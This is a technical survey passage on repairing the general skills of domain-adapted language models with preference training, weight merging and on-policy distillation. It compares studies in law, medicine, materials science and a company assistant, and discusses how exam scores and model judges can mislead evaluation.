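SFT on the legal data lowered the Llama models' instruction-following by 13.5%. DPO recovered about 87% of that loss, leaving a deficit of 1.7%. Qwen and Gemma had lost only 2% to 3% after SFT. DPO also raised the completeness of Llama's answers from 14.1% below the original to 4.8% above it. It only partly restored Llama's ability to keep track of instructions across a conversation, which had fallen by 16.6%. Mathematics also recovered partially, and programming less consistently.

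Thede and colleagues also asked whether SFT or DPO does more damage to a healthy model. In their main experiments, SFT had a higher learning rate than DPO and used different data, so they ran a comparison that matched the number of examples, the mix of domains, the learning rate and the batch size. SFT caused an average loss of 12.66%, and DPO 2.71%. Even with matched settings, the two methods may not have taught the models the same amount about law. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of DPO's preference learning from that of its anchor to the original model, which SFT lacks.

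The same uncertainty applies to the recovery of Llama's instruction-following. DPO used the original model as the reference even when it followed SFT, so the training drew directly on the model whose behaviour it was supposed to restore. The study has no run with the ordinary setup, where the fine-tuned model is the reference, so a team using that setup can't count on recovering 87%. The models also hadn't been through CPT. Their losses came from a single pass of SFT, half of it on general examples, which is much milder than training on billions of tokens of raw text.

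The models generally kept their legal skill after DPO. On LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, the 8-billion-parameter Llama was 9.6% above its original score after SFT alone and 18.9% above it after both SFT and DPO. The medical results were erratic. On a test of giving suitably firm or cautious health advice, the same model went from 34% below its original score after SFT to 35% above it after DPO. On a test of recognizing cause and effect in medical papers, it went from 17% above to 49% below.

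In another medical test, a language model judged answers to patients' questions against the original model's answers. The 8-billion-parameter Llama won 8.9% of these comparisons after SFT and 86.5% after DPO. DPO should do best on this test because its training data included pairs that ranked medical advice by the qualities being judged.

Thede and colleagues also tried GRPO on the legal data with three mid-sized models. The average loss was about 4%, close to DPO's, but Llama lost noticeably more in instruction-following and output format. Together with the StatLLaMA results, this suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't protect these skills unless the reward measures them.

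Much larger domain projects also use DPO. For example, Thomson, a legal and tax model with 397 billion parameters, has two DPO stages.

### When the preference data come from another domain

Teams that repair a domain model often have to rely on general preference data, because comparisons by lawyers or doctors are expensive. Whether the lessons carry over to the domain is a separate question, and Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, tested it. In their main experiment, they trained the Llama 3.1 base model with 8 billion weights to summarize Reddit posts, then tested it on news articles. A language model judged how often its summaries beat those written by people:

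| Training | Win rate on Reddit posts (%) | Win rate on news (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on Reddit | 59.6 | 36.1 |
| SFT, then DPO, on Reddit | 89.9 | 58.1 |
| SFT, then GRPO, on Reddit | 62.6 | 58.8 |

DPO and GRPO did equally well on news, each adding about 22 points on articles they had never trained on. The gap between Reddit posts and news is wider for DPO (31.8 points, against 3.8 for GRPO) because DPO improved much more on Reddit posts. Karouzos and colleagues stress this gap and conclude that DPO specializes too much in its training domain, but the gains on news are fairly encouraging for a team with only general preference data.

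The training before DPO also mattered. After SFT on news and then DPO on Reddit pairs, the model won 56.8% of comparisons on news. Adding a round of SFT on Reddit summaries between the two raised this to 65.6%. Karouzos and colleagues think the extra round brought the model's answers closer to those in the preference pairs before DPO began. A domain model may likewise benefit from some general SFT before general preference training, though they did not test a model after CPT.

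Preference pairs from the target domain helped most. The team had a stronger model write news summaries and treated them as preferred to human-written ones. DPO on these pairs, after SFT on the same summaries, brought the news win rate to 78.5%, compared with 62.9% when the stronger model summarized Reddit posts instead. Using a tenth of the news pairs worked almost as well. The drawback was that the summaries were monotonous, with about 10% following a stock pattern that began with "The article discusses", compared with 0.2% of human-written ones.

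DPO can also undo gains from SFT. In a different model, OLMo 3, SFT raised the share of safe responses to prompts about violence to 95.6%, but DPO then cut it to 63.1%. Two other preference methods kept it above 95%.

### The alignment tax

Preference training can itself damage a model, which limits its use as a repair. Ouyang and colleagues reported this damage, known as the alignment tax, for InstructGPT, and Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) later studied it systematically in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*. They fine-tuned OpenLLaMA, an open model with 3 billion weights, on conversations and then applied a simple form of RLHF. In each round, the model generated several answers to each prompt, a reward model selected the best, and the team fine-tuned the model on those answers. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension got steadily worse, while common-sense reasoning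 improved at first and then declined.

The team compared many remedies, including stopping early, LoRA, and penalties for changing the weights or the outputs. Each preserved skills at the expense of reward. Averaging the weights from before and after RLHF gave nearly the best trade-off:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{before}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\text{after}}$$

Lin and colleagues recommend α = 0.2. They also tested a refined version of the averaging, which uses a different α for the lower, middle and upper layers, on Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model that its developers had trained with DPO. This raised Zephyr's win rate against GPT-4 from 8.1% to 9.3% and its reading comprehension score from 37.5 to 38.9. They acknowledge that averaging reduces the tax without eliminating it.

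CapTrack confirms the trade-off. When Thede and colleagues merged fine-tuned models with the originals, giving more weight to the original preserved general skills but reduced the legal gains, whichever merging method they used. Most of the loss of general skills came from SFT, however, and DPO after SFT repaired some of it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, also argues against treating the tax as inevitable, since its size depends on the training and the tests. The tax persists in reasoning models. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), stronger safety training has reduced their general ability more, and the known remedies still leave a small loss.

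In Yuan's experiment, DPO reduced the same model's accuracy much more on some tasks than on others. Most of the preference pairs favoured long analytical answers over shortened ones. Yuan repeated the training with eight random seeds and tested three tasks. Accuracy fell by only 0.55 points at extracting details from filings and by 3.5 points at writing structured requests to software tools. It fell by 30 points on the third task, which required the model to answer with only a category label.

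The pairs included no examples of the labelling task, and a preference for long answers is a plausible reason for the collapse. Yuan treats this as a hypothesis because the study covered only three tasks and didn't measure how closely each one's format matched the preferred answers. Extraction didn't collapse, although the pairs had no examples of it either. As in the worked example above, the preferred answers hardly gained any probability. More than 96% of the growth in the margin came from making rejected answers less likely, even with an SFT term that supported the preferred ones.

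Partway through training, accuracy on the extraction task was 62% under strict scoring and 99% when the scorer accepted "1" for "Item 1". Strict scoring would have misrepresented the result, because the model could still do the task and had changed only the wording of its answers.

The measured size of the alignment tax also depends on the baseline model. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) defines forgetting as the drop in general ability from the reference model, while *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) measures the drop from the pre-trained model. Either baseline can make a repair look better than it is. If the reference is a domain model that has already lost 15 points on IFEval, DPO that leaves the score unchanged counts as causing no forgetting, even though the assistant is still 15 points worse than before domain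 training.

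## Materials-science and clinical models: exam scores against the quality of written answers

Lu, Luu and Buehler (2025), in *Fine-tuning large language models for domain adaptation*, compared most of these training stages in materials science. They started from base and instruction-tuned models and tried different sequences of CPT, SFT, preference training and merging. For preference training they used DPO or ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization). ORPO adds a penalty to the SFT loss for favouring rejected answers and needs no reference model. Their main finding was that a merged Llama 3.1 8B or Mistral 7B model could outperform both of the models it combined, but this didn't necessarily hold for a model with 1.7 billion weights.

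Researchers at Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute, applied part of this approach to clinical models. They ran CPT on an instruction-tuned model and merged the result with the original, without SFT or preference training. In two 2026 papers, they measured exam knowledge and the quality of written answers separately, and the results don't always agree.

### How SLERP merging works

The merging method is called SLERP, short for spherical linear interpolation. It treats a block of weights as one long list of numbers, which defines an arrow in a space of many dimensions. A plain average of two models takes the midpoint of the straight line between the two arrowheads. SLERP follows the arc between them instead. If a is the original model's arrow, b is the domain-trained model's arrow and Ω is the angle between them, then

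$$\mathrm{SLERP}(a,b;t)=\frac{\sin((1-t)\,\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,a+\frac{\sin(t\,\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,b$$

The number t sets how far along the arc the merged model lies, from 0 (the original) to 1 (the domain model).

Two arrows of length 1 at a right angle, (1, 0) and (0, 1), have a plain average of (0.5, 0.5), which has a length of only 0.71. SLERP with t = 0.5 gives (0.71, 0.71), which keeps the length at 1. *BioMistral* (2024), which describes a family of medical models, similarly justifies using SLERP on the grounds that direct averaging often loses a significant amount of information.

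SLERP and plain averaging probably give similar results when one model was trained from the other, because the two models' weight vectors then point in nearly the same direction. At an angle of 5 degrees, the plain average is 0.1% shorter than the SLERP result. Neither Fraunhofer paper compares the two methods. Unlike the DARE-TIES method that de Haan and colleagues used in astronomy, SLERP needs no third model as a reference, so a team can use it on a damaged assistant even if the developer has not released the base model.

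The Fraunhofer team varied t from layer to layer, using a schedule from Lu, Luu and Buehler. In the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, t goes from 0 at the bottom of the network to 1 at the top, with some ups and downs in between. In the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, it goes from 1 to 0. For all other weights, t is 0.5. The team said it wanted to keep domain knowledge in the attention layers and general reasoning in the feed-forward layers. But t averages 0.5 across the layers of each type, so the feed-forward layers keep as much of the domain training as the attention layers.

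### Eight clinical models

*When Does Continual Pre-Training Help*, the later of the two papers, applies this method to eight instruction-tuned Qwen models, four from the Qwen2.5 family (0.5 to 7 billion weights) and four from Qwen3 (0.6 to 8 billion). The team trained each model for one pass over 7.3 million German web documents on medicine, about 9.5 billion tokens. During each run, they saved 18 copies of the model, called checkpoints, and merged each one with the original model.

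They measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions in German on anatomy, clinical knowledge and college medicine, plus a translated set of medical exam questions. They divided each checkpoint's accuracy by the original model's. For written answers, they gave the merged model and the original the same 216 medical prompts, also translated into German. GPT-5-mini judged which answer was better or whether they tied, and a statistical model converted these judgments into a ranking score, where 0.5 means the two models performed equally well.

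The ranking scores rose steeply and typically levelled off within two to three billion tokens, at 0.61 to 0.70 for Qwen2.5 and 0.53 to 0.64 for Qwen3. Exam accuracy rose more gradually. To compare the two speeds, the team fitted a curve to each measure:

$$y(x)=y_0+(A-y_0)\left(1-e^{-x/\tau}\right)$$

Here x is the number of training tokens, y₀ is the starting level, A is the level where the curve flattens, and τ sets the pace of improvement. The curve reaches 90% of its total gain after τ × ln 10 tokens, or about 2.3τ. The median was 1.7 billion tokens for the ranking scores and 3.5 billion for exam accuracy.

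Only six models had an exam curve clear enough to use. The ranking score settled before exam accuracy in five of them, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). The lag also varied a lot. For Qwen3-0.6B, the ranking score settled after 1.2 billion tokens and exam accuracy after 6.3 billion, whereas for Qwen3-8B they settled after 1.9 billion and 2.6 billion.

If a team stopped training after two billion tokens because the judge's scores had stopped rising, a model with the median values would have 93% of its gain in ranking score and 73% of its gain in exam accuracy, according to the fitted curves. Qwen3-0.6B would have only about half of its exam gain.

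### What improved first

GPT-5-mini also rated the answers from 1 to 5 on five qualities. Helpfulness, clarity and engagement peaked early. Factual accuracy kept improving until the end of training, most visibly in the two larger Qwen2.5 models, and closely tracked the exam scores.

The team checked this without a judge by comparing how often each token appeared in a model's answers and in the original model's. Their measure, Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if both sets of answers use each token at the same rate and 1 if they share no tokens. It reached 90% of its total change after a median of 1.9 billion training tokens, close to the figure for the ranking scores, though only five of the eight models gave a usable curve. The researchers conclude that the early gains mostly reflect style, and that a model can pick up the style of medical text before it gains much medical knowledge.

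With longer training, factual knowledge caught up in some models but not in all. Qwen2.5-0.5B's final exam accuracy was slightly lower than the original's, even though the judge ranked its answers higher. For the smallest models, the judge declared most comparisons a tie. A third test, HealthBench, grades answers in health conversations against physician-written criteria. Only Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-0.6B, the models with the clearest exam gains, scored higher on it than their originals. Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B scored lower than theirs, although GPT-5-mini had preferred their answers. The team used only 180 HealthBench prompts, most of them machine-translated, so small differences in these scores mean little.

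Exam accuracy also made a smaller model look closer to a larger one than the ranking of their written answers did. After training, Qwen3-4B reached more than 92% of the exam accuracy of the unadapted Qwen3-8B, but its ranking score against that model rose from 0.19 to 0.30, still far from parity.

### What merging repaired

The researchers also tested the original, CPT-only and merged models on general skills in German. School mathematics (GSM8K) suffered most from CPT. The scores are percentages:

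| Model | Original | After CPT | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 4.3 | 0.1 | 3.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 31.6 | 24.7 | 32.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 44.5 | 40.7 | 45.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.0 | 62.8 | 65.7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 9.4 | 5.1 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 34.7 | 32.3 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 71.2 | 57.9 | 72.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.8 | 72.0 | 76.2 |

Merging recovered all 13 points that Qwen3-4B had lost, but only 62% of what Qwen3-8B had lost. The large gains in some other models are unlikely to come from new mathematical skill, since the training text was about medicine. Qwen2.5-7B may have become better at reading German problems or at giving its answer in the expected form.

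These results show that merging can undo the damage to mathematics. They are much weaker evidence about instruction-following, because the study didn't use IFEval or a similar test. The judge also ranked answers only from merged and unadapted models. Without a ranking for the models after CPT alone, we can't tell how much merging restored the quality of their written answers.

### Higher exam scores, worse answers

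The same group's earlier paper has a clear case of the two measures pointing in opposite directions. Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, trained three instruction-tuned models on the same medical documents, this time for two passes, and merged them in the same way. Their average scores on the German medical questions were:

| Model | Original | After CPT | After merging |
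|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 49.7 | 56.3 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.1 | 64.9 | 65.3 |
| Mistral Small, 24B | 71.9 | 73.5 | 74.9 |

GPT-4.1-mini, the judge in this study, preferred the merged version of both 7B models to the original. For Qwen2.5, the merged model won 66% of the comparisons and the original 33%. With the 24B model, the judge preferred the original. Doll and colleagues suggest that this may be because they had not tuned the merge settings for larger models. The merged 24B model had the highest exam score of all, but its three-point gain is uncertain because the score has a standard error of 1.5 points.

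GPT-4.1 also checked 216 answers from each model for 14 kinds of fault. The merged 24B model's answers had about as many faults as the original's, so the check doesn't explain the judge's preference. In the 7B models, invented facts, omissions and overconfidence became less common, but the answers became wordier.

GPT-4.1 found unexpected switches between languages in 207 of the merged Mistral 7B's 216 answers, compared with 12 of the original's. A German clinic could hardly use such a model, yet its exam score had risen by nearly seven points and the judge, GPT-4.1-mini, still preferred its answers to the original's. This casts doubt on both the exam and the judge. A multiple-choice exam can't detect language switching because the model never has to write a sentence.

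The models also learned less medicine than their exam gains suggest. Doll and colleagues trained another copy of Qwen2.5-7B on the same amount of random German web text, of which less than 1% was medical. After merging, it scored 62.9% on the medical questions, so about three fifths of the improvement didn't depend on a medical collection. The team attributes this to the quality of the web text and the extra training in German.

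Fine-tuning can have the same effect in law. Chen, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Pre-Training is (not) What You Need in Domain Adaption*, fine-tuned two instruction-tuned models on Taiwanese legal tasks with LoRA and no CPT. They tested the models on 662 multiple-choice questions from the bar and judicial exams and on 40 criminal-law essay questions. GPT-4o graded the essays against reference answers:

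| Model | Multiple choice (%) | Essay grade |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo | 27.2 → 37.8 | 74.3 → 62.0 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 38.8 → 36.6 | 68.3 → 51.4 |

Mistral Nemo's exam score rose by more than ten points, but its essay grade fell by twelve. A team looking only at the multiple-choice scores would have considered this a success. The essay grades come from one judge and few questions, but both models' grades fell by a wide margin.

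### Who judged the answers

No doctor ranked the answers in either Fraunhofer study. For the later one, the team chose GPT-5-mini as the judge after testing six OpenAI models on 100 pairs of answers. They measured how often each model agreed with GPT-5.4, the strongest of the six, correcting for chance. GPT-5-mini scored about the same as models that cost much more, so it is a good substitute for GPT-5.4, but this test would have missed any bias common to OpenAI's models.

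Language models used as judges are known to favour long answers, answers that resemble their own style, and answers in a particular position. The team randomised the order to address the position bias. Both studies used correctness, clarity, completeness and relevance as judging criteria. A longer answer often seems more complete, and the merged 7B models in the earlier study had become wordier. Part of their advantage could therefore come from length, and neither study reports rankings adjusted for it.

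A judge model also needs medical knowledge to recognise medical errors. GPT-5-mini's factual ratings agree with the exam scores, which is somewhat reassuring because the exam doesn't depend on a judge. Ratings by physicians would be better evidence.

These biases matter for repair as well as evaluation, because developers often use a language model's verdicts as the reward in reinforcement learning. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help* warns that a judge like this one would reward a model for adopting a medical tone well before its facts improved. It recommends tracking knowledge separately during training, and suggests that criteria tied to specific content, like those in HealthBench, would be a better source of reward. DPO would have the same problem if a judge of this kind chose the preferred answers.

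### Preference training when the model has to explain itself

Exam questions can provide preference data without a judge, because the correct answer is known. Kawakami, Suzuki and Iwasawa (2025), in *Stabilizing Reasoning in Medical LLMs with Continued Pretraining and Reasoning Preference Optimization*, used them to train a Japanese medical model. They ran CPT on the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with Japanese medical text, then had the model explain and answer questions from the national medical licensing exam. Their preference pairs ranked verified explanations above the model's own explanations that reached the right answer, and ranked both above explanations that reached a wrong one.

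They compared DPO with reasoning preference optimization (RPO), which adds the SFT loss on the preferred answer to the DPO loss:

$$L_{\text{RPO}}=L_{\text{DPO}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{SFT}}$$

The extra term, which the team weighted heavily by setting α to 10, is meant to keep preferred answers from losing probability.

They tested the models on later exams in two ways, once asking for the answer alone and once asking for an explanation first. Both prompts included three worked examples. The scores are percentages of the available points:

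| Model | Answer only | Explanation first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B base model | 80.2 | 71.0 |
| RPO without CPT | 83.8 | 80.7 |
| CPT | 86.7 | 83.4 |
| CPT, then DPO | 86.8 | 84.8 |
| CPT, then RPO | 86.8 | 86.8 |
| Qwen's own assistant | 80.2 | 82.2 |

Preference training after CPT showed no apparent benefit when the model gave only answers. When the model had to explain first, DPO added 1.4 points and RPO 3.4, which removed the penalty for explaining. Qwen's own assistant and GPT-4o scored 2.0 and 1.5 points higher, respectively, when they explained first, a benefit the RPO model still didn't get.

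The gain may come from imitating the preferred explanations rather than from learning the preferences. With α at 10, RPO heavily weights imitation, and Kawakami and colleagues didn't test SFT alone on the same material. The training questions also came from earlier years of the same exam, so practice with its format could explain part of the gain. On four other sets of medical questions, RPO raised the average only from 71.0% to 71.6%. The team scored only the final answers, so a correct answer with poor reasoning could get full marks.

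Preference training had the opposite effect on a Taiwanese legal model. Chen and colleagues built it from an 8-billion-weight chat model already adapted to Traditional Chinese, with CPT on about 107 billion tokens, mostly Taiwanese and German legal text, followed by SFT on general and legal examples. They then tried DPO and ORPO separately:

| Stage | Bar and judicial exams | Law journal questions | Court symposium cases |
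|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 24.9 | 33.5 | 51.4 |
| CPT, SFT | 28.6 | 33.5 | 53.1 |
| CPT, SFT, ORPO | 25.4 | 29.3 | 45.7 |
| CPT, SFT, DPO | 24.5 | 28.5 | 43.9 |

The last column reports a test in which the model read the arguments from a legal discussion and then had to choose a position. DPO lowered its score on this test by nine points and left it worse than the original chat model on all three.

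The preference data is the likely cause. Chen and colleagues used the reference answer as the preferred one and the model's own output as the rejected one. Unless they removed the cases in which the model was right, the training also penalised correct answers. They too suspect this choice of pairs, along with too little variety in the data and poorly chosen settings. They graded no essays from the models trained with CPT, so the effect of DPO and ORPO on those models' legal writing is unknown.

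## A company assistant: the original model as teacher

In the Taiwanese legal model, preference training treated the model's own answers as mistakes, and the model got worse. A model's own answers are more useful for repair when a reliable judge grades them in detail. *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), a research post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes such a repair, with the original assistant as the judge.

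The company wanted an internal assistant that knew its documents and still followed instructions. The team continued training Qwen3-8B, an instruction-tuned model, on the documents. They measured knowledge with questions about the documents and instruction-following with IFEval. Training on the documents alone raised the knowledge score from 18% to 43% but cut the IFEval score from 85% to 45%.

The team then tried replay. They didn't have Qwen's own training data, so they took prompts from Tulu 3, a public collection of chat and instruction data, and had the original Qwen3-8B answer them. A mixture of 70% documents and 30% chat data protected most of the instruction-following, though the model learned less about the company. Finally, they ran on-policy distillation on Tulu 3 prompts, with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher and no company documents. The scores are percentages:

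| Model | Questions about the documents | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18 | 85 |
| Trained on documents only | 43 | 45 |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36 | 79 |
| The same mixture, then on-policy distillation | 41 | 83 |

Distillation recovered four of the six points that the mixed training had cost:

$$\frac{83-79}{85-79}\approx 67\%$$

With a loss this small, the share is only a rough figure. It would have been 50% if the final score were one point lower, or 83% if it were one point higher. Replay did much more than distillation to protect instruction-following, accounting for 34 of the 38 points between the final model and the one trained only on documents. The team reports no attempt to repair the model that had fallen to 45%, so the experiment doesn't show how well distillation works after severe damage.

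Distillation also raised the knowledge score by five points, although that stage included no training on documents. The team describes this as positive transfer from chat ability to knowledge. The model may instead have become better at answering questions from what it had already learned, as AstroMLab's model did after training on an answer format.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Distillation*, a guide to reproducing the work, reports that the IFEval score recovered within about 100 training steps. At the post's default of 64 prompts per step and four answers per prompt, 100 steps would use 6,400 prompts and 25,600 answers.

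### How on-policy distillation works

The student is the model under repair, and the teacher is a frozen copy of the original assistant. Training repeats four steps:

1. The student writes an answer to a prompt.
2. The teacher reads the answer and computes the probability it would have given each token, based on the same preceding text.
3. Each token receives a score, which is the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's.
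4. An update makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely. The updated student then writes new answers.

With x for the prompt and y_t for the token at position t, the score is

$$s_t=\log P_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log P_{\text{student}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Suppose the prompt forbids commas, but the student writes one. The student had given that comma a probability of 0.5, and the teacher gives it 0.05. The score is log(0.05/0.5), or about −2.3, so the update makes a comma less likely there. If the teacher had given it a probability of 0.8, the score would have been log(0.8/0.5), or about +0.47.

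The average score over everything the student might write at that point equals minus the KL divergence between student and teacher. Suppose the only alternative to the comma is the word "and", and the student gives it a probability of 0.5 and the teacher 0.95. The score for "and" is about +0.64, so the average is 0.5 × (−2.30) + 0.5 × 0.64 = −0.83, and the divergence is 0.83.

This is close to the RLHF objective without the reward, leaving only the KL penalty. The original assistant replaces the usual reference model, so the penalty pulls the damaged model back towards it. The team notes that the change can take a single line of code in software for reinforcement learning with such a penalty.

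On-policy distillation combines a feature of SFT with a feature of RLHF:

| Method | Who writes the training answers | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | People or another model | On every token |
| RLHF | The model in training | One score for the whole answer |
| On-policy distillation | The model in training | On every token |

SFT trains the student on good answers but doesn't teach it to recover from its own mistakes. If the student makes an early error that never occurs in the examples, it has to continue from text unlike anything in its training, and the errors can build up. RLHF does train on the student's own errors, but a low score doesn't show which part of the answer was wrong.

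The post illustrates the token scores with a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student treated it as arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The teacher's probabilities penalised the tokens that began the mistaken lines of reasoning. The wrong final answer received almost no penalty, because it followed predictably from the text before it.

Detailed feedback also saves computation. In a separate experiment on mathematics, the team trained a model with reinforcement learning and then distilled the result into a fresh copy of the starting model. Distillation reached the same level in about a seventh to a tenth of the steps, and the team estimates that it took 50 to 100 times less computation. It needed fewer steps because the student copied solutions that the teacher had already found through reinforcement learning. Anyone repairing an instruction-tuned model already has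 a suitable teacher in the original model, so they don't need to train one with reinforcement learning first.

However, the teacher scores only the tokens the student writes. If the student almost never shows a behaviour, training has little to reinforce, and SFT may have to introduce the behaviour first. This is another reason for caution with badly damaged models, though a model that scores 45% on IFEval still follows many instructions.

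### Why the team distrusted supervised fine-tuning

Thinking Machines Lab tried several ways to preserve instruction-following with SFT, and none kept the original IFEval score. Mixtures of documents and chat data preserved most of the ability when at least 30% of the data was chat. But the score fell with every mixture, even when the training set was 100% chat data written by the original model. It fell early in training, levelled off and then rose slightly as the learning rate declined towards zero, but never fully recovered. With LoRA, the model learned less about the documents and still lost instruction-following.

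The team then removed the documents and the replay mixture. They had Qwen3-32B, a larger model, answer Tulu 3 prompts, and fine-tuned it on its own unfiltered answers. At the start, the examples exactly matched the model's own output distribution, so there was nothing to learn, but its IFEval score still fell. The team writes that any practical learning rate has this effect, though they plot only one run, at the rate chosen for the company documents.

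Their explanation is that a limited batch of answers never matches the model's probabilities exactly. If a model begins half its answers with "Sure", a batch of ten might contain seven such answers, and training on that batch makes "Sure" more common. The model then differs from the one that wrote the examples, so the remaining examples are no longer its own. The team thinks errors accumulate from there, as they do when a model imitates answers it didn't write. In on-policy distillation, the student keeps writing new answers and the teacher stays fixed.

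The two formulas suggest a further reason. If student and teacher are identical, every token in on-policy distillation scores exactly zero and the weights don't change. SFT raises the probability of whatever token the example contains, even when the model already gives that token the right probability. These updates cancel out over very many examples, but not within a single batch. This also fits the slight recovery late in training, because smaller steps make the random updates less harmful.

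If this is right, the teacher's probabilities may matter as much as the new answers. The team could test this by having the teacher score a fixed set of answers, but they report no such run. Padmanabhan and colleagues' split-context distillation does use a teacher's probabilities on fixed text, and it preserved most of their models' instruction-following.

These SFT runs also don't show whether SFT can repair a damaged model, because they all started from models that already followed instructions well. They show only that SFT can lower a high score. A more direct test would be to fine-tune the model that scored 79%, or the one that scored 45%, on the original assistant's answers to the same Tulu 3 prompts. SFT might have brought the 45% model to within a few points of the original.

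### Does on-policy training forget less?

Two studies of how models learn new tasks support the team's preference for on-policy training. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 assistant on mathematics, science questions or tool use, with dozens of settings for SFT and for GRPO. They checked its older skills on six tests, including IFEval. The older skills stayed nearly level as GRPO improved the new one, but they declined with SFT, most steeply after training on mathematics.

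To find the cause, they compared four methods on the science questions:

| | Trains only on correct answers | Also learns from wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own current answers | Simple reinforcement learning | GRPO |
| Fixed answers from elsewhere | SFT | SimPO |

SimPO is a preference method similar to DPO but without a reference model. Both methods in the upper row preserved the older skills better than both in the lower row, so the advantage came from on-policy answers, not from wrong answers. SimPO's result suggests that repairs with fixed preference pairs could damage older skills. DPO did little damage in the experiments by Thede and colleagues, but they used the original assistant as the reference.

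Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, ran a comparison closer to repair, because one of the skills they taught was instruction-following itself. They trained Llama and Qwen assistants on prompts with checkable instructions, using either GRPO or SFT on correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama. They then measured the average loss on tests of knowledge, mathematics and safety. The figures are percentage points:

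| Model | Method | Gain in instruction-following | Average loss on other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | SFT | 25.2 | 27.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | GRPO | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | SFT | 24.2 | 5.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | GRPO | 17.0 | 0.2 |

SFT taught more instruction-following but did far more damage elsewhere, especially to Llama. Llama's win rate against GPT-4 on a chat test also fell from 41.6% to 23.5% after SFT on the checkable instructions, but rose to 43.1% after GRPO. A team that repairs a domain model with SFT and measures only IFEval could miss a loss like this.

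The study also tested whether it matters when the model writes the answers. The model still forgot a great deal when it trained on correct answers it had written before training began. It forgot little or nothing if it wrote a new set at the start of each pass through the data, and it did at least as well as ordinary SFT on the new task. These results fit the Qwen3-32B experiment, in which the answers also came from the model's starting state.

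It may also explain why on-policy rephrasing failed for Padmanabhan and colleagues. The original model rewrote the documents only once, before training, so the text was on-policy only at the first step. Their result contradicts the idea that a model can train on any text it has written without forgetting, but a model could still forget less if it keeps writing new answers during training.

Researchers disagree about why fresh answers help. Shenfeld and colleagues argue that on-policy training finds a solution close to the original model, and that forgetting depends on the KL divergence from that model, measured on the new task. This divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting in their language-model runs. They also built a small image-classification problem where they could calculate the correct labels closest to the original model's predictions. SFT on those labels caused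 even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which suggests that fixed examples can be safe if they are close enough to what the model would produce.

Chen and colleagues found a weaker link, with a correlation of 0.52 between divergence and forgetting. The Qwen3-32B result also seems to count against the theory, because SFT harmed the model even though the training examples started at zero divergence. But the theory is about how far the model ends up from its starting point, and training did move Qwen3-32B away from it. Chen and colleagues also found that removing the KL penalty from GRPO usually made no difference, so the penalty isn't the main reason GRPO causes less forgetting.

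Shenfeld and colleagues cast doubt on another part of the Thinking Machines account. Earlier research found that reinforcement learning changes only small parts of a network, and Thinking Machines suggests that this is why instruction-following is fragile. Shenfeld and colleagues traced the pattern to bfloat16, a compact number format that rounds very small weight changes to zero. When they used a more precise format, performance was the same but the changes were no longer confined to small parts of the network.

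Both studies show that on-policy training does less harm to an undamaged model's other abilities. That is encouraging for using it to restore instruction-following, but neither study trained a model on documents and then tried to restore what it had lost.

### Learning the documents on-policy

Thinking Machines Lab uses on-policy training only to restore instruction-following, not to teach the model the documents. On-policy training may cause less forgetting, but the model learns from text it writes itself, and it can't write facts it has never seen.

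Two later projects tried to avoid this problem. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) reports that an on-policy distillation method reached 89% strict accuracy on questions about facts missing from the original model's training. SFT reached 80%, and continual pre-training did poorly. In *Beyond Passive Imitation*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) used on-policy distillation during continual pre-training. They stopped at points in mathematical text where the next token was hard to predict, had the student generate its own continuation of up to 512 tokens, and had a frozen teacher score it.

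Ordinary next-token training on a billion tokens of this text made a small Qwen3 base model worse at mathematics, while the on-policy version made it better. The same next-token training improved a Llama model, so the harm depended on the model as well as the method. Zheng and colleagues tested base models on mathematics, so their results don't show whether the approach would protect an assistant's instruction-following.

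### When the original model teaches too much

Distilling from the original model can also erase what the student has learned since. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, took a small model that had improved at mathematics through reinforcement learning and distilled it from its version from before that training. The student lost the entire gain. When they used a larger teacher from the same family, which scored slightly higher than the student, the student fell to about the same level as in the first experiment.

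Li and colleagues conclude that the student copies the teacher's way of reasoning, whatever the teacher's test scores. A bigger or stronger model is therefore not automatically a better teacher. Thinking Machines Lab found something similar when it used replay to preserve Qwen3-8B's abilities. Chat answers from Qwen3-8B itself preserved them better than answers from Qwen3-32B.

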